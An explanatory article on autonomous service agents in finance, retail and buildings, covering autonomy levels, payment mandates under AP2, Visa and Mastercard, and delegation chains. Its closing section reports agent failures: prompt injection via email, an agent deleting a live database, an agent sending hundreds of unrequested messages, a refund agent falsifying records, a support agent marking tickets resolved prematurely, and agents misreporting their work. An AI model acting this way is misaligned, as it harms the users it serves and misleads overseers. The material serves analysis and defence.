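# Autonomous Service Agents in Finance, Buildings and Retail: Oversight, Accountability and Failure

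## What service agents are and who stands behind them

A service agent is software that acts for a person or a company. It might pay a gas bill, buy a flight, answer a customer's complaint, reorder stock for a shop or turn down the cooling in an office block at night. Most service agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. Engineers connect the model to tools such as a browser, a payment card, an order system or a building's thermostats, and the model picks which tool to use and when. Banks and shops have run automatic systems for decades, but the ability to state a goal in a sentence and leave the steps to the software is newer.

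Published definitions agree on that core. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes an AI agent as a system that interprets open-ended instructions, breaks the goal into steps and calls on other tools to carry them out. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, uses a similar definition. Mills complains that companies now call old rule-following workflows "agentic" even though they involve little autonomy. A genuine agent, Mills writes, decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. This test works well for telling agents apart from the things people most often confuse with them.

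### Chatbots, standing orders and human agents

A chatbot that only informs is not a service agent because it has no means of acting. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators work together, similarly distinguishes ordinary generative AI, which responds to queries, from agents, which act on the user's behalf. A chatbot asked which savings account pays the most interest produces a list, and the customer still has to open the account. If the maker lets the chatbot submit the application, it becomes a service agent. The difference depends on what the software is permitted to do, so an update can turn a chatbot into an agent overnight.

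A standing order moves money, but the software has nothing to choose. If a tenant tells the bank to send £600 to the landlord on the first of every month, the tenant has fixed the amount, the payee and the date, and the bank will keep sending £600 even if the rent goes up to £650. An agent told to "keep my rent paid" can decide how much to send and to whom. It could read the landlord's email about the increase and send the right sum, but it could also read a fraudster's email about the landlord's "new bank details" and send the money there.

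The word "agent" also has a much older legal meaning. A person whom a collector sends to bid at an auction is an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. Software cannot consent, and the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the bidder takes a bribe from the seller, the collector can sue the bidder, but nobody can sue a program.

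Legal scholars disagree about how much of agency law to keep for AI agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify what can go wrong: the agent has information that the principal lacks, has discretion, and may serve somebody else's interests. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions very quickly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They use the law of human agents to specify which harms to avoid and software engineering to prevent them, mainly through the interfaces that programs use to make requests of one another, which can block a request whatever the agent attempts. Both articles keep the law's list of problems, but neither expects a program to respond to penalties as an employee would, so the law has to apply to the people and companies around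 it.

### The parties to a train ticket

Mills gives an everyday example. Someone asks an agent to find a train from London to Cardiff that evening and book a standard fare. The agent checks the person's diary, works out whether they can get to Paddington in time, and pays using permissions they gave it earlier.

The traveller is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the agent. The train company, on the other side of the transaction, is a counterparty, and so is the bank that handles the payment. The mandate is the traveller's instruction, including its limits (Cardiff, this evening, standard fare).

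A deployer is a company that uses an agent in its own business. This purchase may not have one, since the traveller may have got the assistant directly from its provider. If the traveller's bank offers the booking agent inside its own app, the bank is a deployer. The train company is also a deployer if it uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a passenger's agent may then have to dispute a refund with the railway's agent. One side can also use a chain of agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, as an agent's "user", so a general assistant that passes the booking to a specialist rail agent is that agent's user. The traveller remains the principal throughout, and the booking is still charged to the traveller's card.

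### Whose side the agent is on

Some agents act for a consumer. Mills reports that the US investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which carry out trading strategies on criteria the customers set. Robinhood also lets those agents spend on a credit card. The customer is the agent's principal and the platform is a counterparty, even though the customer may think of it as "my broker".

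Other agents deal with customers on a company's behalf. Desai and Riedl describe an online retail business whose chief executive used AI tools to set up the site, generate advertisements and handle customer service. The business is both principal and deployer. A shopper who types a question into the chat window is the counterparty, and the agent represents the shop even if its tone is friendly.

An agent can also run part of a business without interacting with customers. A property company might put an agent in charge of cooling an office tower. The agent reads the temperature sensors and electricity prices, adjusts the chillers, and orders a repair when a pump starts to fail. The property company is both principal and deployer. The tenants and the repair firm are counterparties, though the tenants may not know the agent exists until their floor gets too warm.

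These positions can be hard to tell apart. A bank chooses and configures the savings agent in its app and may profit from what it recommends, even though the agent appears to act for the customer. Mills points out that bank apps, general-purpose platforms and independent agents each have their own incentives.

### Five roles for the person in charge

Engineers have long graded how much the principal still does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely, and notes the better-known levels for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues built a five-level scale for AI agents and named each level after the role left to the human. Mills adopted this scale for retail finance in July 2026.

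| Role of the person | Who does what | Mills's example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the work and uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings products while the person refines the search |
| Consultant | AI leads and the person gives guidance | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences |
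| Approver | AI prepares or starts actions and the person signs off key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within limits the person set in advance, and the person monitors | AI executes approved actions and logs them for review |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that this is a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, while a far more capable agent that asks before every step has low autonomy. Greater capability does, however, create pressure to grant more autonomy. Mills cites measurements by the research group METR in which the length of software task that leading models can finish alone about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in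 March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That success rate is impressive in programming but far too low for paying a mortgage.

Mills is inconsistent about the "consultant", which is the human's role. In the executive summary, the AI compares and recommends while the human decides. In the diagram that the table's examples come from, the AI leads and the human only advises, which is what Feng and colleagues meant. The difference matters to a customer who wants to know who picked the new account. Mills also changes the meaning of "observer". Feng and colleagues' observer can only read the logs and hit an emergency off-switch, while Mills's has set boundaries beforehand. Mills's version seems more useful for commerce, since a person who caps an agent's spending at £200 has exercised a good deal of control before the agent does anything.

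On Mills's version of the scale, a Robinhood customer whose agent trades on preset criteria is an observer, or an approver if the customer confirms each order. The retailer's chief executive was an observer of the customer-service software, at least if its answers reached shoppers before he saw them. The scale describes only the principal's side, so the shopper has no place on it. The cooling agent's manager might be an observer when the agent adjusts the temperature between 21 and 24 degrees, but an approver for any repair over £1,000. It is therefore safer to assign a level to each kind of action than to a whole product. Mills expects something similar in finance, with more automation for routine, reversible tasks and stronger controls where the stakes are high.

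Mills expects few people to reach the bottom row, and thinks consumers will be pure observers only "in rare cases". One reason is the Senior Managers Regime, the UK rules that make named executives personally answerable for parts of a financial firm. Mills thinks the regime works well up to the consultant level, is harder to apply at the approver level, and comes under real pressure at the observer level, where a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

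### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, and arguments about agents go wrong as a result. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles for AI, distinguishes the three. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability is the expectation that someone can explain why they acted as they did and, after a bad outcome, will act to secure a better one. Liability means adverse legal consequences.

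The online retailer's case shows how responsibility, accountability and liability differ. Its software quoted customers the wrong prices. Desai and Riedl report that the chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. They do not discuss what caused the wrong prices, which determines who was responsible. If the model had a correct price list and still invented a figure, the provider was largely responsible, but if someone at the shop uploaded last year's list, the shop was. Accountability fell on the chief executive, who stood by the quotes and changed what he could. Liability never came up because he honoured the quotes without disputing them.

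If he had refused, a customer would most naturally have pursued the retailer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's incorrect statements about bereavement fares and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That chatbot only gave information, so a company can lose money even on software that takes no actions. The retailer might then have recovered the money from its provider if their contract included an indemnity, a promise to cover such losses, but that contract would not bind the customer. A provider could therefore cause a pricing error for which the retailer is legally liable and which the chief executive has to explain.

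### Use and trust

Financial firms have adopted AI quickly. Mills cites a 2026 industry survey in which 81% of firms were adopting it at some level. Agentic AI barely appeared in related surveys two years earlier, but more than half of industry respondents now pilot or deploy it, though mostly for narrow tasks under human oversight.

Consumers are well behind. For the Mills Review, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account through an online panel in April 2026. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) found that 67% use AI for some purpose. Of the 92% who do at least one personal finance task, 16% use AI to help, chiefly to summarise information or suggest what to do. Only 14% of those who use AI for these tasks have given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, or about 2% of everyone surveyed.

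Far more people say they would delegate. Yonder showed each respondent three versions of one imagined service, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts. It found that 36% would definitely or probably use an AI that makes recommendations, 30% one that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone on preset instructions or goals. For moving money between accounts, 16% would use the version that acts alone. Respondents were reacting to a paragraph of description, and they all saw the versions in order of rising autonomy, which may have sharpened the contrast. The gap between 20% and 2% is also a good reason not to treat the answers as a forecast.

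The reasons people gave also changed with the AI's autonomy. Saving time was the strongest driver of willingness to use an AI that only recommends, but ranked seventh of eight for one that acts alone. The strongest drivers for an AI that acts alone were feeling less stressed, avoiding mistakes and avoiding fraud.

26% of respondents regard tools like ChatGPT as a reliable source of financial information or advice. The figure is 57% among people who already use AI for their finances. Young investors may trust AI even more, though the FCA's headline comparison, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026), is a weak test of that. FStech reported that the July survey covered 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them.

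Yonder asked people what they could do if something went wrong after they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to complain or make a claim. Among those who already use AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed they had protection, about twice the rate among all respondents.

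## How a user grants authority to an agent

A mandate is the authority that a principal gives an agent, together with limits on what the agent may do, how much it may spend, whom it may deal with and how long the authority lasts. The traveller who asked for a standard fare to Cardiff that evening gave a mandate in one sentence. An agent's mandate is usually much narrower than its technical power. If the traveller hands over a credit card number, the agent can spend up to the card's limit in almost any shop, though its mandate covers one train ticket. The schemes that payment companies have built since 2025 mostly try to restrict an agent's technical power to what its mandate allows.

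In payments, several schemes also use "mandate" for a digitally signed file. The file only records the authority the person granted and can leave out things they had in mind, so "signed mandate" is a better name for it.

### Four questions that a login blurs

Suppose a woman logs in to an airline's website and buys a ticket. The airline has very little to go on, and it draws four conclusions:

- She is the account holder, because she knew the password.
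- Nobody else is acting, because people normally type their own passwords.
- She may do anything the account permits, because it is her account.
- She meant to buy this ticket, because she pressed the button.

When an agent books a flight for a customer, the airline may identify the customer correctly, but the agent could come from a company the airline has never heard of. The customer may have wanted the agent only to look up prices, or the agent may have picked the wrong day. A system that deals with agents therefore has to check separately who the person is, which agent is acting, what that agent may do, and whether the person meant this particular act.

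### Passwords, tokens and signed mandates

The crudest way to grant authority is to give the agent the password. The agent types it into the login page and gets the same session that the owner would get. Since the airline cannot tell the two apart, it cannot give the agent less power. The owner can withdraw the authority only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other device that relied on it. (Banks have further reasons for refusing shared passwords.)

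An access token is a string of characters that a service issues to one program in place of the password. Most services follow a standard called OAuth. The agent sends the user to the service's own login page, where the user signs in and sees the permission requested, such as "view your bookings". If the user agrees, the service gives the agent a token, which the agent attaches to every later request. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes such a token as expressing consent, scope (what the program may do) and duration. The user can cancel one program's token without changing the password or affecting any other program.

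The permissions a user grants an agent, called scopes, tend to be broad. In October 2026 Meta and the AI company Sierra announced a protocol, built on OAuth, for personal agents that deal with businesses. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, an agent can start as a guest and check whether a product is in stock, and a customer who signs in then chooses between read-only and write access. The protocol may later add finer limits on specific actions. An agent with write access to an airline account could change next month's holiday as easily as tonight's seat, and the access token does not record which change the customer requested.

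A payment card token is a substitute card number that works only under conditions set by the card network. The network can tie the token to one agent, so that a thief or another program can't use it, and can limit the amount and the shop. These conditions control spending well, but the network ordinarily receives the shop and the total but not the items bought.

A signed mandate states what the agent may do in a form that a computer can check. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the text has not changed since it was signed. Unlike the other methods, this lets the shop check whether the agent's authority covers the goods.

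| Way of granting | Who is the person? | Which agent is acting? | What may it do? | Did the person mean this act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Someone who knows the password | Unknown | Anything the account allows | Unknown |
| Access token | The person who signed in to approve it | The program that received the token | Broad kinds of action, such as read or write | Unknown |
| Card token tied to an agent | A cardholder, whom the bank can verify | The agent that holds the token | Pay, within limits on amount and shop | Unknown, unless the network also holds the instruction |
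| Signed mandate | Whoever approved the mandate | The holder of the key that the mandate names | Whatever meets the listed conditions | Yes, if the person approved the final basket; otherwise only the conditions |

### AP2 from instruction to payment

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the first version, in which the user signed an "Intent Mandate" for the general instruction and a "Cart Mandate" for the specific purchase. Google has since replaced both mandates. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

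The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the user's authority into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (a digital wallet, for example), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. The user gives consent on a screen called a trusted surface, which must run on ordinary code without any language model. This rule guards against prompt injection, in which an agent reads text containing hidden instructions and obeys them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing such attacks as infeasible, so it counts every language model as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent.

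When the user is present, a purchase runs as follows:

1. The user asks the shopping agent for a pair of trainers, and the agent fills a basket at the merchant.
2. The merchant returns a signed checkout file listing the items and the price.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
4. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface. Each contains a hash of the checkout file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
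5. The trusted surface shows the user the goods and the price. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates and returns them to the agent.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends that token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
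8. The payment processor verifies that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout, and sends a signed payment receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network.
9. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout receipt. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which models the protocol mathematically, the merchant authenticates the processor's receipt before doing so.

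The agent carries nearly every message here, but it cannot change the price after step 5 without invalidating the signature. The two receipts and two mandates can later serve as evidence in a dispute, though AP2 does not determine who pays. The process is rather elaborate for a user who is already looking at the screen, and the designers note that an ordinary online checkout could often replace it.

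The agent does more when the user is away, for example when it buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reports that Google presented support for such purchases as the main novelty of the protocol's new version. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it is supposed to buy. Before leaving, the user approves *open* mandates, which contain the public key of the agent that may use them and conditions instead of a finished basket. Later the agent fills a basket, receives the merchant's signed checkout, and writes *closed* mandates for that exact purchase. It signs these with its own key and sends them together with the open ones. The credential provider checks the closed Payment Mandate against the conditions in the open one, and the merchant does the same for the Checkout Mandate. If every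 check passes, the payment goes through as it would with the user present. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs may require the user to return.

AP2 currently defines ten kinds of condition. Two concern the checkout and set which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy in what quantity. The other eight concern the payment and include a range for the amount, a list of payees and cards, a window for the payment date, a frequency for repeat purchases and a total budget. In the documentation's sample purchase, an agent buys a $199 pair of limited-edition trainers under a $200 limit, at one named shop, with a mandate that lasts an hour. Anyone may define further conditions. A merchant or provider that does not recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This is the right default, because an agent could otherwise escape a limit by using a merchant or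 provider that did not recognise it.

The phrase "signed by the user" can refer to two arrangements. In one, the user signs with a digital credential from an issuer that merchants trust. In the other, the company that supplies the agent collects the user's consent on its own trusted surface and signs with its own key. In that case, a user who denies approving a purchase would be disputing a record made by the agent's provider.

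AP2 also relies on the shopping agent not to reuse an open mandate. The agent must not present the mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt, and the protocol's designers want that receipt to be inaccessible to the language model. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol does not require them to. An agent with badly written controls might therefore buy two pairs of trainers on a mandate for one.

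### How Visa and Mastercard differ

To join Visa's scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company providing an agent must register with Visa's agent registry, complete certification and get approval before it handles live payments. The consumer then enrols each card once. Visa issues a token for the agent, the consumer's bank can require extra proof of identity, such as a texted code, and the consumer sets up a passkey, a login credential bound to their phone or computer. If the passkey setup fails, the provider cannot create purchase instructions for that consumer unless Visa has approved an exception.

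For each purchase, the consumer authenticates an instruction and the agent requests payment credentials for a specific amount and merchant. Visa compares that request with the instruction, and later compares the shop's payment request with the credentials it issued. Consumers can change or cancel an instruction. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers*, they can also preset dollar limits and merchant categories, or ask to be prompted before each payment. The agent can enter the card details in a shop's normal guest checkout, so the shop need not verify any mandate. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, by contrast, uses AP2's mandates only when both the shop and the platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

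Mastercard's Agent Pay also combines card tokens with authentication. Its distinctive feature is Verifiable Intent, a signed record that Mastercard developed with Google to fit AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, this record binds the consumer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction. The project's description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, distinguishes two modes. For "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards them. For "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", the user signs limits, and the agent adds a signed layer showing what it chose.

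Visa compares the instruction with the purchase inside its own network, and a shop has to rely on Visa for the result. Mastercard has published its format as open source and intends it to work on other payment networks too, so that a merchant or bank can check the signatures itself.

AP2 and Visa also differ in how they identify agents. The key in an AP2 mandate proves that the agent making a purchase is the one the user authorised, but it doesn't show who built the agent, and AP2 leaves shops and commerce platforms to vet agents. Visa's registry does link an agent to a known company. Neither approach helps with agents that never identify themselves. The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* reports that Mastercard is testing a score for the probability that an agent started a transaction. Banks would have little need for such a score if every agent identified itself.

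The schemes may well converge. A FIDO Alliance working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa members is writing payment standards that start from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed shared services for registering and looking up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*.

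Most of this is still in trials. By November 2026, Visa had more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets testing agent payments and had just opened the programme to merchants and payment companies (The Paypers, *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*). In Mastercard's live demonstration, an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions that the customer had recorded in advance (The Paypers, *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*). The website-auditing company Lumar (2026) found no verified production use of AP2 by a third party as of late July.

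### Passing authority on and taking it back

A general assistant may hand a flight booking to a specialist agent, which may hand seat selection to a third, forming a delegation chain. Authority cannot grow along the chain, a rule engineers call attenuation. If A₀ is what the user authorised and A₁, A₂ and so on are what each successive agent receives, then A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. An assistant with permission to spend $500 on flights can let the next agent spend $400 on flights, but it cannot let that agent spend $600 or book hotels.

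Attenuation, which limits each agent to the authority of whoever delegated to it, does not by itself protect a budget. If a user gives an assistant $500 for a whole trip, and the assistant authorizes a flight agent and a hotel agent to spend $500 each, neither agent has more authority than the assistant had, but together they can spend $1,000. Someone has to keep a running total of spending across all the agents. AP2's budget condition requires such a total for repeat payments under one mandate, but AP2 puts delegation from one shopping agent to another outside its scope.

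Ordinary access tokens do not suit chains of agents either. Ibrahim and Li point out that a chain needs several nested tokens, whose contents are fixed when issued, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They propose recording each delegation as a link in a graph, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds". When the flight agent requests something, the system follows the links back to the user and allows the request only if every condition holds at that moment. Breaking the link between the user and the assistant would disable every agent further down the chain. Ibrahim and Li prove that their method preserves the existing permission rules, but they tested its speed on synthetic permission data, and the results might differ for live payments.

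Authority can end by expiry or by revocation. Expiry is more dependable because it needs no message. The file contains an end time, and whoever checks the file compares that with the current time. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, which is easy to apply to a purchase this afternoon but awkward for an agent waiting for a price to drop. According to an unofficial summary by Legal Context Protocol, Mastercard's signed instructions last about 15 minutes when the user confirms the purchase, and between a day and 30 days when the agent acts alone.

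Revocation, or cancelling authority early, works only if whoever checks the authority learns of the cancellation. A service that issued an access token can refuse it at the next request. Visa itself holds the consumer's instruction and checks against it, so it receives the cancellation directly. In AP2, the shopping agent holds the user's copy of the authority, and the documentation recommends that the agent offer a way to manage active mandates. It is odd to make the agent the only way to cancel, since the same designers treat it as a potential attacker. A user who no longer trusts the agent would do better to block the card through the wallet or the bank. Revocation also does not undo a purchase that the agent has already completed.

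### A flight under $500

A traveller in Boston asks an agent to book a flight to San Diego on Friday for under $500, and then goes into a long meeting. Suppose the agent uses AP2 with the traveller absent. The trusted surface displays the conditions and the traveller approves them: a maximum of $500, one particular card, two named travel sites, and expiry at six in the evening. (The file has to give the maximum as 50000, because AP2 defines this limit in cents. The documentation's own example of the condition uses 100.50, which breaks the rule. A developer who followed its style and wrote 500 would cap the trip at five dollars.)

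The agent finds a nonstop flight for $520 and tries to buy it. The credential provider checks the price against the $500 limit, refuses to issue a payment token, and returns a signed error. Without a token, the travel site cannot charge the card. The purchase fails whether the agent misread the limit or obeyed hidden text on a web page. If the agent instead falsely writes $480 in the Payment Mandate for the $520 ticket, the payment processor should catch it, because it must verify that the token matches the checkout.

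Next the agent finds a trip through Chicago for $480, which the travel site has assembled from two separate tickets on different airlines, with 35 minutes between landing at one terminal and departing from another. The price is under the limit, the card and the seller are on the approved lists, the mandate has not expired, and the hashes match, so the payment goes through. The traveller will miss the second flight, and because the tickets are separate, the second airline will probably treat them as a no-show. The signed record still shows that the traveller authorised the purchase.

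AP2 has no built-in condition for connection time or day of travel. Its date condition governs when the payment happens, so a $480 flight on Saturday would also have passed. The traveller could have approved a list of specific flights, because the item condition matches product identifiers. But somebody would then have had to find and review those flights before the meeting, which is most of the work the traveller wanted to avoid.

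| What the traveller expects | Does AP2 0.2 check it? | Could someone write a check? |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays under $500 | Yes | Already exists |
| The flight leaves on Friday | Only through a list of approved flights | Yes, from the itinerary |
| At least 75 minutes between flights | Only through a list of approved flights | Yes, from the itinerary |
| Enough time for this traveller to change planes | No | Partly; it depends on terminals, luggage and how fast they walk |
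| No booking if Friday's event is cancelled | No | Yes, given a trustworthy source for the cancellation |
| A sensible flight | No | No |

To add a condition to AP2, a developer has to supply a name, a data format and a procedure for evaluating it. "At least 75 minutes" can easily be turned into a check this way, but "sensible" can't, because nobody can write a procedure that gives every merchant the same answer. A second language model could assess whether the flight is sensible, and its opinion might be a useful warning. However, AP2 requires verification to run in ordinary, predictable code, and the same inputs that mislead the first model could also mislead the second.

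Other expectations have a clear rule but depend on facts outside the transaction. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a draft extension to the Mastercard scheme of that name, notes that existing conditions cover what the agent buys, for how much and with which credential, but not the circumstances of the purchase. It proposes conditions that, for example, a trading venue is open or an account still has funds, with cryptographic evidence at the moment of purchase. An event's cancellation could be checked in the same way if the organiser published a signed notice, but few organisers do.

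Somebody has to think of an expectation beforehand, even one that is easy to check. The traveller never mentioned the connection because a human assistant would not have needed to be told. Adding rules helps only up to a point. A 75-minute minimum excludes a comfortable 70-minute change at a small airport, and each added condition gives the traveller more to read before approving. Mastercard calls translating delegated intent into enforceable constraints "the decisive challenge". For expectations that are hard to express as constraints, the remaining option is for the agent to show the traveller the Chicago itinerary for approval before paying.

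The documentation says the mandate's conditions strictly bound the worst financial and logical impacts of an agent's bad choices. The credential provider does refuse any single payment over $500. The limit on total spending is weaker, because a faulty agent could use the mandate twice and buy a second ticket if the credential provider and the network let it through. The $500 limit also doesn't cover losses that follow from a bad purchase, such as the price of a last-minute fare out of Chicago or missing whatever the traveller was going to San Diego for.

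## How delegated agents fail

The trip through Chicago in the previous section broke none of the limits that the traveller had approved, but no traveller would call it a job well done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, calls this an agentic delegation failure, which occurs when an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the work. An agent that finishes the job by means the user would have forbidden has therefore still failed. The paper cites a study in which users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even though they rated the result a success.

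### Inability, bad instructions and attacks

In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) describes an errand that went well. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of a consulting firm, asked an agent to arrange a dry-cleaning collection. The agent emailed the cleaner, agreed a time, checked a doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told Greenstein when it was done.

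Suppose instead that the agent could not interpret the camera footage and reported this. It would lack an ability that a better model might have, and Mittal and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of delegation failure. If it had reported the clothes as collected despite being unable to interpret the footage, that would be a delegation failure, because Greenstein expected a true report whatever the agent's abilities.

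An agent can also have an ability but use it unreliably. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish success under given conditions from consistent success over repeated trials. Small error rates compound over a long task. Goldman quotes a former OpenAI engineer's warning that a system with 95% accuracy at each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects an error, the chance of completing all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.7% accuracy at each step. The 36% figure is too low for programming, where errors surface quickly and the agent can try again, but it may be about right for a task such as booking a cleaner, if nobody discovers the mistake until the cleaner fails to arrive.

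A bad instruction is a different problem. If Greenstein had given the agent an old address, the cleaner would have gone to the wrong house, but a competent human assistant with the same information would have made the same arrangement. Comparing the agent with such an assistant is a decent test of whether the instruction was at fault, although real cases can be messier. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to distinguish live systems from those that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev eventually restored with help from Amazon's cloud support. The setup mistake was the root cause, but a careful human engineer might have checked before deleting a database. Grigorev also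 admitted that he "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

In prompt injection, someone other than the principal plants instructions in what the agent reads. AP2 guards against this by keeping language models off its consent screen. Greenstein's agent has to read email, so a stranger posing as the cleaner could ask it for the door code. The attack works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and everything else it reads as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows which words carry authority. An attacker needs a way to get text to the agent, and the agent must have some power worth misusing. Service agents usually meet both conditions. Shopping agents read product pages, a retailer's agent reads complaints, and an agent that manages a building reads invoices from repair firms.

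An attack and a delegation failure may look the same to the victim, who might see a strange payment or leaked data in either case, but the difference matters for prevention. An agent that makes a mistake in one of every thousand ordinary tasks may be good enough for many purposes, but an attacker can look for the conditions that cause the mistake and recreate them every day. Months of good service are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from attack. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, cited this risk when he named OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as the project "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". He made that prediction in January 2026, and the OpenClaw incident described below involved no attacker.

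### The MANDATE taxonomy

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit forums about AI. They read posts from each forum until they had found 15 that described a delegation failure, then sorted the resulting 120 posts into categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and added six categories after reviewing its suggestions. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups and is called MANDATE, after the groups' initials.

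A language model then applied the taxonomy to every post. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, under 3% of the collection. To check the model, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand. About 95% of the failures the model reported in those posts were genuine, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures the researchers found. The true number of failures in the collection is therefore probably well above 6,623.

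| Group | Share of failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); spending far more than the task warrants (9.1%); stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from the agreed plan (11.5%); planning work the user never asked for (1.8%); keeping to a plan after circumstances change (0.5%) |
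| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%), its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%); taking a serious step without asking (4.2%); bypassing a security control (1.3%); asking needlessly (1.2%); acting outside its assigned role (0.8%); giving sub-agents work or powers the user did not authorise (0.6%) |
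| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%); giving way to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flattery or excessive apology (1.3%); overrating its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | A single category |

Most of these posts concern programming, but each main kind of failure has an equivalent in services.

**Overstepping.** The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* relays a Bloomberg report that software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage to automate some tasks, and the agent sent more than 500 unrequested messages to random contacts.

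**False reporting.** In a scenario Mittal and colleagues based on users' reports, an agent handles customer refunds correctly until the company changes its payment keys and the payment system starts rejecting requests. The agent then edits the refund records directly, so the books show refunds that no customer has received, until an audit catches it. The researchers classify this as a failure to adapt to changed circumstances, but a customer waiting for the money would more likely complain about the false record. Categories often overlap like this, and about a third of the posts describing a failure mentioned more than one kind.

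**Ignoring instructions.** A customer tells a grocery agent never to accept substitutes, and the agent accepts oat milk instead of dairy milk because the shop offered it.

**An agent may keep running without making progress.** For example, an agent looking for a hotel room could spend all night reloading a full hotel's page and use up its owner's monthly allowance. A Reddit user reported that an agent "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times".

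**Leaking data.** Another user was surprised when an agent replied with actual customers' names, reservation times and party sizes.

**An agent can meet a measure while missing its purpose.** A company judged its support agent by how quickly it resolved customers' tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed.

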